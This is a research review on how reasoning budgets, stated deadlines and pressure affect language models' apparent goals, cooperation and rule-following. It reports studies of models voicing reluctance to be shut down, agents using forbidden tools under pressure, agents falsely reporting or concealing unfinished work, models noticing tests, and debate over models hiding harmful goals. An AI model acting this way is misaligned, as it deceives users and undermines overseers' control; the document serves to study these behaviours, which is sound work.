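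Those results describe the agents of 2024. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). This rating does not show how a model's choices or scores would change if the model had more time.

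Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. If a model's score on such a task stays flat as its budget grows, the model may not be aiming to do the task well, or it may be unable to tell which of its drafts is better, in which case more time won't help. Giving it reliable feedback on each draft, with the budget unchanged, would help separate these explanations.

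## How reasoning length changes what language models seem to pursue

A budget sweep on a language model usually varies how many reasoning tokens the model can use. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and each new token depends on everything it has written so far. A longer chain lets the model build on intermediate results, but it also means an early mistake can affect more of the later steps.

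Reasoning chains differ in length for two reasons. A user can set a budget, either as a maximum number of tokens or as an effort level such as low, medium or high. Even at one setting, a model might write 800 tokens on its first attempt at a question and 3,000 on its second, because it picks tokens partly at random. This variation is hard to interpret. The extra tokens might change the answer, or the model might write more because it was already having trouble with the question.

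An imposed budget is closer to an experiment, if the model responds to it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested maximums of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded what each model used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting, because the service that passed on the requests converted them into effort levels. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. A plot of GPT-5.1's choices against the requested budget would be flat, and a reader might conclude that extra thinking doesn't affect those choices, although GPT-5.1 had done no extra thinking.

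### Splitting errors into bias and variance

If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how models fail. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

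error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose a coding agent passes a test in 80% of runs. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average squared error is 0.2. The average score is 0.8, so bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the other 0.16 is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, here 0.16/0.2 = 80%. An agent that never passes the test has an error-incoherence of zero.

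Agents with equal success rates can differ greatly in error-incoherence. Given two tests, an agent that always passes one and always fails the other has an error-incoherence of 0%, while an agent that passes each test half the time has 50%.

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current models at the time. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes such as willingness to be shut down. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure compares probability distributions, but a version based on squared distances gave similar results. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step.

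### Natural length and imposed budgets point in opposite directions

Error-incoherence, the share of errors that are inconsistent, rose with reasoning length on every task. It was higher for questions that led to longer reasoning and for software repairs that took more actions. Those questions were also harder, which could explain the pattern even if length had no effect.

Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had similar success rates. Across questions, the longer attempts were more like the agent that passes each test half the time, and the shorter attempts were more like the agent that always passes one test and always fails the other.

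By contrast, larger imposed budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model tested except Sonnet 4. If writing more tokens were enough to make errors less consistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. The result makes it more likely that naturally long reasoning chains are partly a symptom of an attempt going badly. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget may help a model notice mistakes and backtrack, but the models' developers haven't published how their budget settings work.

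Averaging answers also made errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging eight answers reduces the variance to 0.02, and error-incoherence falls from 80% to 33%. Averaging is less useful for an agent that sends emails or deletes files, because those actions can't be averaged.

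### What the critics got right

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, its failures are likely to be inconsistent and not to reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the share of error due to variance doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it would not coherently pursue a harmful goal.

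Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would probably change from one attempt to the next. He added that the paper is about what failures look like, not how often they happen. That describes the measure fairly, but assessing risk requires knowing both. A model with an error of 0.2 and an error-incoherence of 80% has a bias² of 0.04. A model with an error of 0.02 and an error-incoherence of 10% has a bias² of 0.018, so it has less systematic error even though a larger share of its error is systematic.

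RobertM also objected to the word "incoherent", which usually describes behaviour that doesn't fit together or undermines itself. The paper's measure compares separate attempts, so a model that competently pursued one goal throughout each attempt, but a different goal every time, would score as highly incoherent. One author agreed in the discussion that the term had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The critics were right on this point, and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues now refers to incoherence in errors.

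A commenter raised the related problem that the best strategy is sometimes random. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves but has the single goal of winning. The problem matters for games and negotiations but hardly applies to the exam questions in the study, where choosing at random is never better than giving the correct answer.

The exchange about deception is harder to settle. RobertM argued that a model hiding a harmful goal could look friendly and incoherent while researchers measured it. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. David Johnston, who partly defended the paper, added that a capable system with the wrong goal has little reason to act at random, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against such a goal. Both replies assume that the test gives the model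 a reason to act on its goal. A model that wanted power would gain nothing by missing a chemistry question in GPQA, so its errors there would come from not knowing enough chemistry. The results are therefore weak evidence about goals that the tasks give a model no reason to pursue.

The critics have the better case on the effect of model size. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that more intelligent systems were less coherent in two of the paper's three main comparisons. But one of those was a survey of 15 people's opinions, and the other used the small networks trained to imitate an optimiser. The revised blog post calls the relationship inconsistent and the finding about longer tasks the most robust.

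### What comparing attempts at one question leaves open

Comparing long and short attempts at the same question answers the simplest form of the objection about difficulty. If the long attempts are less consistent, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the whole pattern.

The link between longer reasoning and inconsistent answers doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency. A model may recall a relevant fact early in some attempts and answer quickly, but fail to recall it in others and try several approaches. The question itself could also produce the pattern. If a short argument can make only one of four options look plausible, but a longer argument can be found for any of them, long attempts will end in more varied answers whichever model is used. Only the imposed budgets changed length directly, and they produced no general rise in error-incoherence.

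Error-incoherence also combines failures with different causes. A coding agent might lose track of an instruction it read an hour earlier, fail to run a check that would have revealed a problem, or resolve a conflict between two instructions differently each time. All three can make its results vary. Repeating the instruction just before the agent acts would help with the first problem, and prompting it to check would help with the second. Any variation that remained after both changes would be better evidence of unstable priorities.

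### When more reasoning gives worse answers

Longer reasoning can also shift a model's average answer, which matters more for its apparent goal. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. They studied imposed reasoning budgets and, separately, natural variation in reasoning length between attempts.

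In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five irrelevant statements, and when DeepSeek-R1 chose how long to reason, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

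The reasoning texts suggest that the models tried to use all the information in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the distraction. Someone who saw only the long attempts might reach a more complicated explanation, that the model was trying to solve a probability problem and didn't care about the fruit. The models also applied complicated solutions to trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one version, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognise.

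Adding examples to the prompt can help test whether the objective has changed. In a second task, Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. When the prompt included examples of other students and their grades, Opus 4 kept relying on study hours at every reasoning budget. A model that had stopped trying to predict grades would have had no reason to use the examples, so longer reasoning had probably led it to a worse theory of what affects grades.

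Inverse scaling was far from universal. Models remained accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. On logic puzzles, imposing larger budgets had mixed effects, but when models chose how long to reason, nearly all were less accurate on their longer attempts. As with error-incoherence, longer reasoning looks worse when the length varies naturally than when a budget is imposed, perhaps because a model that is stuck keeps writing.

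### Statements about self-preservation

Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being shut down. In one question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must choose between being okay with this and not. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1.

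Sonnet 4's explanations also changed. Without extended reasoning, it typically denied having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people, while questioning whether the feeling was real or simulated.

Long reasoning could reveal a desire to survive that short reasoning had hidden, or it could create the preference it seems to uncover. In the first case, Sonnet 4 might have a well-practised denial that it gives when it has little time, much as people in a hurry press a key they have practised for days. In the second, once the model has written a paragraph about a subtle reluctance, that paragraph becomes part of the text from which it produces its answer.

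Noise could explain much of the change in the numbers. If Sonnet 4's answers became more random, acceptance would move from 60% towards 50%, and 47% is only slightly beyond that. Hägele and colleagues did find that Sonnet 4's answers to one question about being disconnected switched between the two options on almost every attempt. But they chose that question because its answers varied unusually widely, so we can't infer from it how random the other answers were. Noise doesn't explain, however, why the model's language became more emotional.

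Even a consistent answer would show only what the model says about shutdown, and the model might act differently if someone tried to turn it off. The result is also an exception among the 15 sets of safety questions that Gema and colleagues tested, most of which showed flat or noisy trends. Sonnet 4 on this set was the only case of consistent inverse scaling that they highlighted as a safety concern.

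### Reasoning models in economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses games with payoffs. One is the common-pot game that Rand, Greene and Nowak gave to hurried students, except that each of the four players contributes either all of their 100 points or nothing. A player always earns more by keeping the points, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200.

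GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%, and most of the drop had occurred by five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced cooperation by more than half.

They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in this game and in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player can keep 100 points or give the other player 200.

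| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Common pot | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

Every reasoning model cooperated less, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The first three rows compare different models, whose training may have changed their choices in other ways. Only the last row compares one model with its reasoning turned off and on, and its cooperation fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The experiment with GPT-4o also used a single model and found a much larger drop, but it imposed a structure on the reasoning. In one trial, GPT-4o's own list of steps ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. GPT-4o had not been told to maximise its own points, so that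 goal seems to have come from its reasoning.

The reasoning models weren't simply maximising their own points, either. o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points, although a player always does better by keeping its points, however many it starts with. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. The players did not know how many rounds there would be, so o1 may have done poorly because it failed to foresee how its choices would affect the others.

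Li and Shirado compare their findings to the claim that people are generous by intuition and selfish on reflection. The 21-laboratory replication weakens that comparison because it found no average effect of time pressure on human generosity.

### Tests on newer models

Newer reasoning models do not seem generally uncooperative. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies. On average, the models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with partners that exploited them. Overall, each model cooperated in a little over half of rounds, about as often as Claude 3.5 and more often than GPT-4o.

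These models would seem selfish to an observer who saw them only with an exploitative partner, and kind to one who saw them only with a generous partner. Neither selfishness nor kindness predicts both results, but reciprocating the partner's behavior would produce roughly this pattern.

The models diverged in the last round. Against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. Defecting against a cooperating partner earns 7 points, compared with 5 for cooperating, but in earlier rounds the partner can retaliate. GPT-5.2's defection suggests that its earlier cooperation was at least partly a way to earn points. This is a good example of a goal that stays hidden until circumstances change, although the change here was the end of the game rather than longer reasoning.

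De Melo and colleagues also tested a game in which cooperating is always better for the player. The newer models cooperated every time, compared with about 60% for the older ones. Even with reduced thinking budgets, the newer models did better than the older ones, so training probably accounts for much of the improvement. De Melo and colleagues say that isolating the effect of reasoning would require varying a single model's thinking budget. The comparison is also weaker because they asked the newer models to explain every decision but didn't ask this of the older models in the main runs.

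Kraishan did vary the budget within single models, but studied biases in judgment rather than cooperation. Each of the 30 management scenarios had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number or whether outcomes were described as losses or gains. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of these details in any of the four reasoning models. Only the irrelevant number consistently moved answers in the same direction as it moves people's.

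Asking the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced that effect in all five relevant scenarios, although with so few scenarios the result could be due to chance (p = 0.057). This suggests that what a model writes may matter more than how much it writes. But GPT-5.1's reasoning was too short to show how several thousand tokens would affect its choices.

### Longer reasoning and recognising a test

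A model allowed to reason for longer may also be more likely to realise that it is being tested. If this realisation changes its behaviour, an experimenter could mistakenly attribute the change to better planning.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of three models. The prompts told the models that they were helping real users, and half the prompts were written in the style of AI researchers. The thinking versions identified the situation as a test 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points more often. They noticed clues, such as an unusually well-structured request, that the non-thinking versions tended to explain away. The two versions of each model also differed in training, so the extra reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

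Baek and colleagues asked the models to judge whether they were in a test, which may have made them look for clues. Models seem to raise the possibility much less often when they aren't asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), an automated judge checked the reasoning of 15 models for signs that they recognised a test. It flagged fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of the models. The true rate could be higher, because a model might recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

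These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of Sonnet 4's change on the shutdown questions suspicion could explain. If longer reasoning made a model suspicious in an extra 5% of attempts, suspicion could account for at most 5 of the 13 percentage points, even if it changed the answer every time. If the increase were 30.8 points, suspicion would have to change the answer in about four out of ten of those attempts to account for all 13. The figures come from other models, so they can't show how much suspicion affected Sonnet 4.

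It is also unclear which way suspecting a test would push a model's answers. A model hiding a wish to survive should accept shutdown more often when it suspects a test. Baek and colleagues suggest that a model might instead try to please AI safety researchers by producing the alarming behaviour they seem to be looking for. A rise in self-preserving statements could then reflect this attempt to please, and would not show what the model would do elsewhere.

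The way a test is presented can also affect how long a model reasons. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), prompts framed as an evaluation made GPT-OSS-20B's responses more than 1,000 characters longer, with little change in accuracy. These prompts also asked for visible reasoning, which may be the main reason for the extra length. A researcher who only compared long and short responses could mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of reasoning.

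### Revealed goals, changed goals and noise

The within-question results on error-incoherence look mostly like noise. Longer attempts succeeded about as often as shorter ones but varied more, and that pattern doesn't point to a particular goal. The fruit and grade tasks show a consistent shift, but the models seem to have still been trying to answer the question and misjudged which information was relevant.

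GPT-4o's drop in generosity is the best evidence of a changed goal, though only in the sense that the reasoning introduced a consideration that then determined the choice. It is weak evidence that GPT-4o had been selfish all along, because the game's instructions didn't specify an aim and GPT-4o supplied one in its reasoning steps. Sonnet 4's statements about shutdown could reflect a hidden preference, a preference produced by the reasoning, or greater randomness in its answers, and the averages can't distinguish between these. None of these studies clearly shows extra reasoning revealing a goal that the model already had.

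Experimenters could test this better by running one model through the common-pot game at several budgets, recording the tokens it actually uses, and varying how much the pot grows. Contributing 100 points returns 50 to the player if the pot doubles and 150 if it grows sixfold. As its budget grows, a model that wants points for itself and needs time to work out the payoffs should contribute less when the pot doubles and more when it grows sixfold. If reasoning merely makes the model less generous, it should contribute less in both cases. If reasoning makes it more random, it should move towards contributing half the time in both.

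## How language-model agents act under stated deadlines and shrinking resources

People in a hurry decide on less evidence and fall back on habits more often. A language model with "ten minutes left" in its prompt has new information, but it may still be able to reason for as long as before. A limit is binding if something enforces it, such as a clock that ends the run, and merely stated if it appears only in the model's input.

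Suppose a company's database is down. The approved repair tool keeps failing, a forbidden one would work, and a manager tells the agent that only ten minutes remain. If the agent uses the forbidden tool, it may be putting the repair ahead of the rule because obeying the rule now makes it less likely to finish in time. It may be imitating the hurried employees in its training text. It may also have taken the message to mean that the manager cares more about the database than about the rule. None of these explanations requires the deadline to reduce the agent's computation.

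### Knowing the time and having less of it

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer against an enforced deadline of four, five or six minutes. Each message used time at 150 words a minute, while reasoning used none. Every pair knew the deadline at the start, but only half the pairs also saw the seconds remaining with each message.

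Pairs with the countdown reached a deal in 32% of negotiations, compared with 4% for pairs without it. Both groups reasoned for about the same length (67 and 65 tokens per message), so extra reasoning can't explain the gap. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of minutes, at least 98% of pairs reached a deal. Someone who watched only the timed pairs without a countdown might miss this and conclude that both sides were holding out for better terms. In follow-up tests, phrases that conveyed urgency sometimes worked better than the exact number of seconds, so the wording can also matter.

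A stated limit can also change how much computation a model uses before it stops on its own. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave agents engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, then repeated the tasks with shorter limits. With the full limits, agents ended 91% of the runs themselves rather than running out of time. The Claude models tended to stop after about the same share of whatever limit they had, so they worked for less time when it was shorter. By contrast, *Timely Machine* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B failed to shorten its reasoning when its time budget fell by a quarter, and overran.

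### A safe tool that fails and a harmful one that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models in situations like the database example. Each of the 979 scenarios gave the model a task and two simulated tools. The instructions said either tool would complete the task, but forbade one and described the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so the model could finish only by using the forbidden one.

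The model first had up to 12 turns without pressure. It then received 12 messages, each more pressing than the last, from senders ranging from automated systems to board members, and had up to 12 more turns after each message. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: time, scarce resources, financial losses, threats to the model's own survival, offers of more power, and hints that nobody was checking. The time messages described deadlines that shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the resource messages described processing power falling from nearly full capacity to under 1%, but these limits existed only in the messages.

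The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the harmful tool at any point.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the second gives the model up to 13 times as many turns in which to break the rule. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the harmful tool in each of the 13 stages, regardless of the messages, it would use the tool in 1 − 0.953^13 = 47% of scenarios, almost exactly the observed figure. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so extra opportunities explain less of its 77.8%.

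The messages seem to have had an effect, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after one. But the effect may have little to do with shortage. On average across the models, 35% of the runs that ended in a violation did so before any pressure, and another 23% did so after the first and mildest message. A model that had given up also received the next message, and could have taken it as an instruction to try something else. Runs with the same number of turns and a neutral "please continue" would show how much the pressure itself added.

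The kind of pressure made little difference. Average scores ran from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial losses, with time at 46.4% and scarce resources at 48.2%. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name mattered more. With the same warnings in place, the average rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the tool, they answered "no" over 99% of the time. So the models could state the rule, but if they had a fixed preference for the task over the rule, we would not expect the tool's name to matter this much.

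### Pressure that builds up as options run out

An agent may also discover during a task that it can't succeed within the rules. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, call the resulting tension agentic pressure, which grows as permitted options disappear and failure becomes more serious. In their example, an agent has to reach Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. It searches the railways, finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, tries alternatives, and finally books a flight as an "exception". When the same deadlock is presented without urgent wording, the agent explains that no permitted route is available.

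The researchers adapted three existing agent benchmarks and added a medical scenario, again making goals conflict with rules. The table shows the average share of applicable rules that each model followed and the share of tasks in which it succeeded. For impossible tasks, a justified refusal counted as success.

| Model | Rules followed, low → high pressure | Success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
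| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to achieve their goals. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, since under pressure it followed fewer rules and succeeded more often. Gemini and the two Qwen models followed fewer rules but succeeded less often, which would also happen if the high-pressure tasks were simply harder.

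Jiang and Tang's main remedy, pressure isolation, keeps urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the system that makes plans. It reduced the fall in rule-following from 13.0 to 4.7 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, from 22.4 to 12.5 for Gemini, and from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. They take this as confirmation that perceived pressure causes the violations. But seven-eighths of the fall remained for GPT-4o, so something else about the tasks probably matters more for that model. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan increased the fall slightly, to 18.0 points. Checking each plan against the rules before acting gave only a 3.2% improvement in preliminary tests.

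A follow-up by Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), *Agentic Pressure*, expresses the idea as a formula:

pressure = σ( (W / r) · M )

In the formula, W is the work still needed, r is the remaining capacity, M is a multiplier for the user's urgency, and σ describes how sensitive the model is. If 10 steps of work remain and the agent has 20 steps left, W/r is 0.5. If failed attempts then use up 10 steps without reducing the remaining work, the ratio rises to 1. An urgent message can raise the pressure by the same amount through M without removing any steps. The formula has separate terms for binding and stated limits, but it is a conceptual sketch, and the experiments did not measure the terms separately.

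### Whether agents misreport their work

An agent that can't finish a task can say so or report success anyway. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email and shopping. An automated judge compared what each agent told the user with what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 24.8% of the runs that the judge could classify, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12.7%, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7% and Claude Opus 5 in none.

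Some limits were enforced. In 55 tasks, a service stopped answering queries after a set number, although the agent could still take other actions and report honestly. In one inbox-clearing task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. Other pressure was only stated, such as a notice that an operation would permanently retire the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such a notice while editing a playlist. It made the additions the user wanted, abandoned the removals, and mentioned only the additions.

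The two kinds of pressure overlap because the available instructions for the query limits include an incentive that weights completion 1,000 times more heavily than an incomplete result. The results also don't show which kind leads to more deception. Messages from authorities produced the largest number of misleading reports for most models, but these messages appeared in 190 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues give counts for each category rather than rates. They built a version of every task without pressure but report deception rates only for the versions with pressure.

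A follow-up by Zhang and colleagues shows why the missing rates matter. They reran 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after an authority's notice, this time delaying the notice until turn 15. Many runs ended before then. The judge still found six misleading reports, four of them in runs where the notice never arrived.

An agent can give a misleading report without lying. Most of the cases were false statements, which the judge counted whenever the record contradicted them, even if the agent had not yet seen the contradicting result. For example, an agent may write "done" in the same message as a command that then fails. Concealment is better evidence of an aim to mislead, because the judge required proof that the agent already knew the fact it left out. Concealment accounted for 18 of the 109 Gemini 3.1 Pro cases that the judge could categorise.

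### How people respond to similar conflicts

If models break rules under pressure because they imitate people, pressure should change their choices in the same ways it changes people's. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) gave people and seven models the same 1,200 workplace dilemmas. In one, a large customer will cancel unless the company builds a custom feature, which company policy forbids. Respondents could follow the policy, make an exception or pass the decision to a superior. The five kinds of pressure included a personal bonus and a private instruction from an executive, but no deadline.

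Without added pressure, people followed the policy 71.8% of the time and made exceptions 10.9% of the time. Under pressure, they followed it 42% to 52% of the time. Exceptions rose to 20.1% when a bonus was at stake and to 33.4% when an authority encouraged them. GPT-5 also followed the policy less under pressure, but mainly because it passed on more decisions. That share rose from 31.3% to between 54% and 72%. When breaking the policy would earn a bonus, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss made exceptions at most 4% of the time.

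Imitation alone would not produce that resistance to bonuses, which Kawarada and colleagues attribute to training against self-serving behaviour. Models also differed in how often they made exceptions without pressure. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 made them in 68% to 76% of the basic dilemmas, so a high rate under pressure would be weak evidence that pressure caused the exceptions. An exception is also not always a mistake, since people who saw the same dilemma agreed only slightly more often than chance.

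In the other experiments, a model that seems to put the task above the rule when it has two tools might have asked a superior for help if it had that option.

### From a broken rule to a ranking of values

To conclude that a model values the task above the rule, an experimenter has to exclude the other explanations for its choice. Each of those explanations implies that a different change would reduce the rule-breaking.

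| Explanation | Change that should reduce rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| The model trades the rule against finishing on time | a permitted route fast enough to meet the deadline |
| It imitates hurried people | the same deadline in calm wording |
| It infers that the user would accept a violation | a statement that the user would rather miss the deadline |
| It thinks less before acting | the same deadline with the length of reasoning held constant |

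Most assistants learn to be helpful, so an agent's behavior may well reflect what it thinks the user wants. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes agents that choose suppliers for a company and treat the requirement to use a certified one as something to weigh against saving the company money. Such an agent might obey at once if the company said that certification mattered more than savings.

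An experiment has to vary the actual limit and the stated limit independently to separate their effects. For example, an agent could have 10 or 40 turns, and its prompt could either mention a 10-turn limit or leave limits out. If the agent breaks rules more often whenever the prompt mentions 10 turns, even when it has 40, the stated limit is causing the change. The shortage itself is the cause if rule-breaking rises when the agent has only 10 turns and doesn't know it.

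None of these studies made that full comparison. Sehgal and colleagues came closest. They kept the same enforced deadline and varied what the agents knew about it, but their negotiations involved no rule to break. Wang and colleagues enforced the budgets in their six-problem contests, which also involved no rule to break.

*EAIR* (2026) instead kept a spending cap fixed at $40 per quarter and varied the pressure on groups of agents to meet performance targets while handling customer contacts. The paper reports violations in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. The difference of five runs could be chance, and the strong version changed the wording, the consequences and the manager's warnings together. In 47 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap, several agents had made payments that were each within their individual limits. The overspending could have come from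 poor coordination, though an observer who saw only the total might conclude that the agents valued their targets above the cap.

### From test scenarios to ordinary use

Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the pressure they apply is only text, with no material consequences, and suggest that the risks in real deployments are therefore higher than their figures. The risks could also be lower, because an agent at work may have working tools and a person to ask, while *PropensityBench* removes every permitted way to finish. Models may also detect that a scenario is a test, which could make their behaviour more or less risky. The models differ so much that one model's results do not reliably predict another's.

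The rates also apply only when an agent is already in a deadlock. If the approved tool fails permanently in one task in 1,000, and the model then breaks the rule 46.9% of the time, it breaks the rule in about one task in 2,100. Estimating how often deadlocks happen would require records of agents doing ordinary work, which these experiments don't provide.

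## Measuring goal-directedness when computation is limited

A model can look very determined when it breaks a rule to finish a task, or indifferent when it gives up early. Researchers have tried to replace such impressions with scores for goal-directedness. Some scores measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and others measure how fully the system uses its abilities to pursue the goal. A tight computation or time budget can distort both kinds of score.

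### Dennett's test

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. One of his examples is a chess computer that does not take a knight because the capture would eventually lose its rook.

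The test is harder to apply to a chess program with one second per move. A perfectly rational player who wanted to win would not take a defended pawn with its queen, so the prediction fails if the program does. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances require. But he set aside limited powers of inference as an especially knotty problem, so anyone who wants to turn the test into a measurement has to decide how to revise.

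Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made an early attempt. They compared two descriptions of a system. A "device" reacts to what is in front of it, for example by turning whenever it meets a wall. An "agent" takes the best action for some goal, except for a share ε of its actions, which are mistakes. If both descriptions start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

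M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed behaviour, averaged over possible goals and values of ε. M_d is the corresponding average probability for the device descriptions.

The test was applied to paths through a small grid with four balloons as possible goals. It classified a system that went round in circles for 25 steps as a device. It classified another as an agent, with odds of about 98,000 to 1, even though that system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The test can therefore identify an agent despite a lot of bad planning.

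Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agent and device descriptions is less reliable when its model of agents leaves out some of the behaviour. One system headed for a balloon, then turned and went to a different one. They found overwhelming evidence that it was an agent when their model allowed for changes of goal, but the device description fitted better when the model did not. Similarly, an observer who overlooks an agent's time limit could conclude that the agent has no goal.

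### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two predictions of what the system will do. One comes from a Boltzmann model of an agent that pursues a particular utility function U, and the other comes from guessing at random. For a task made up of steps, such as a maze, the score is

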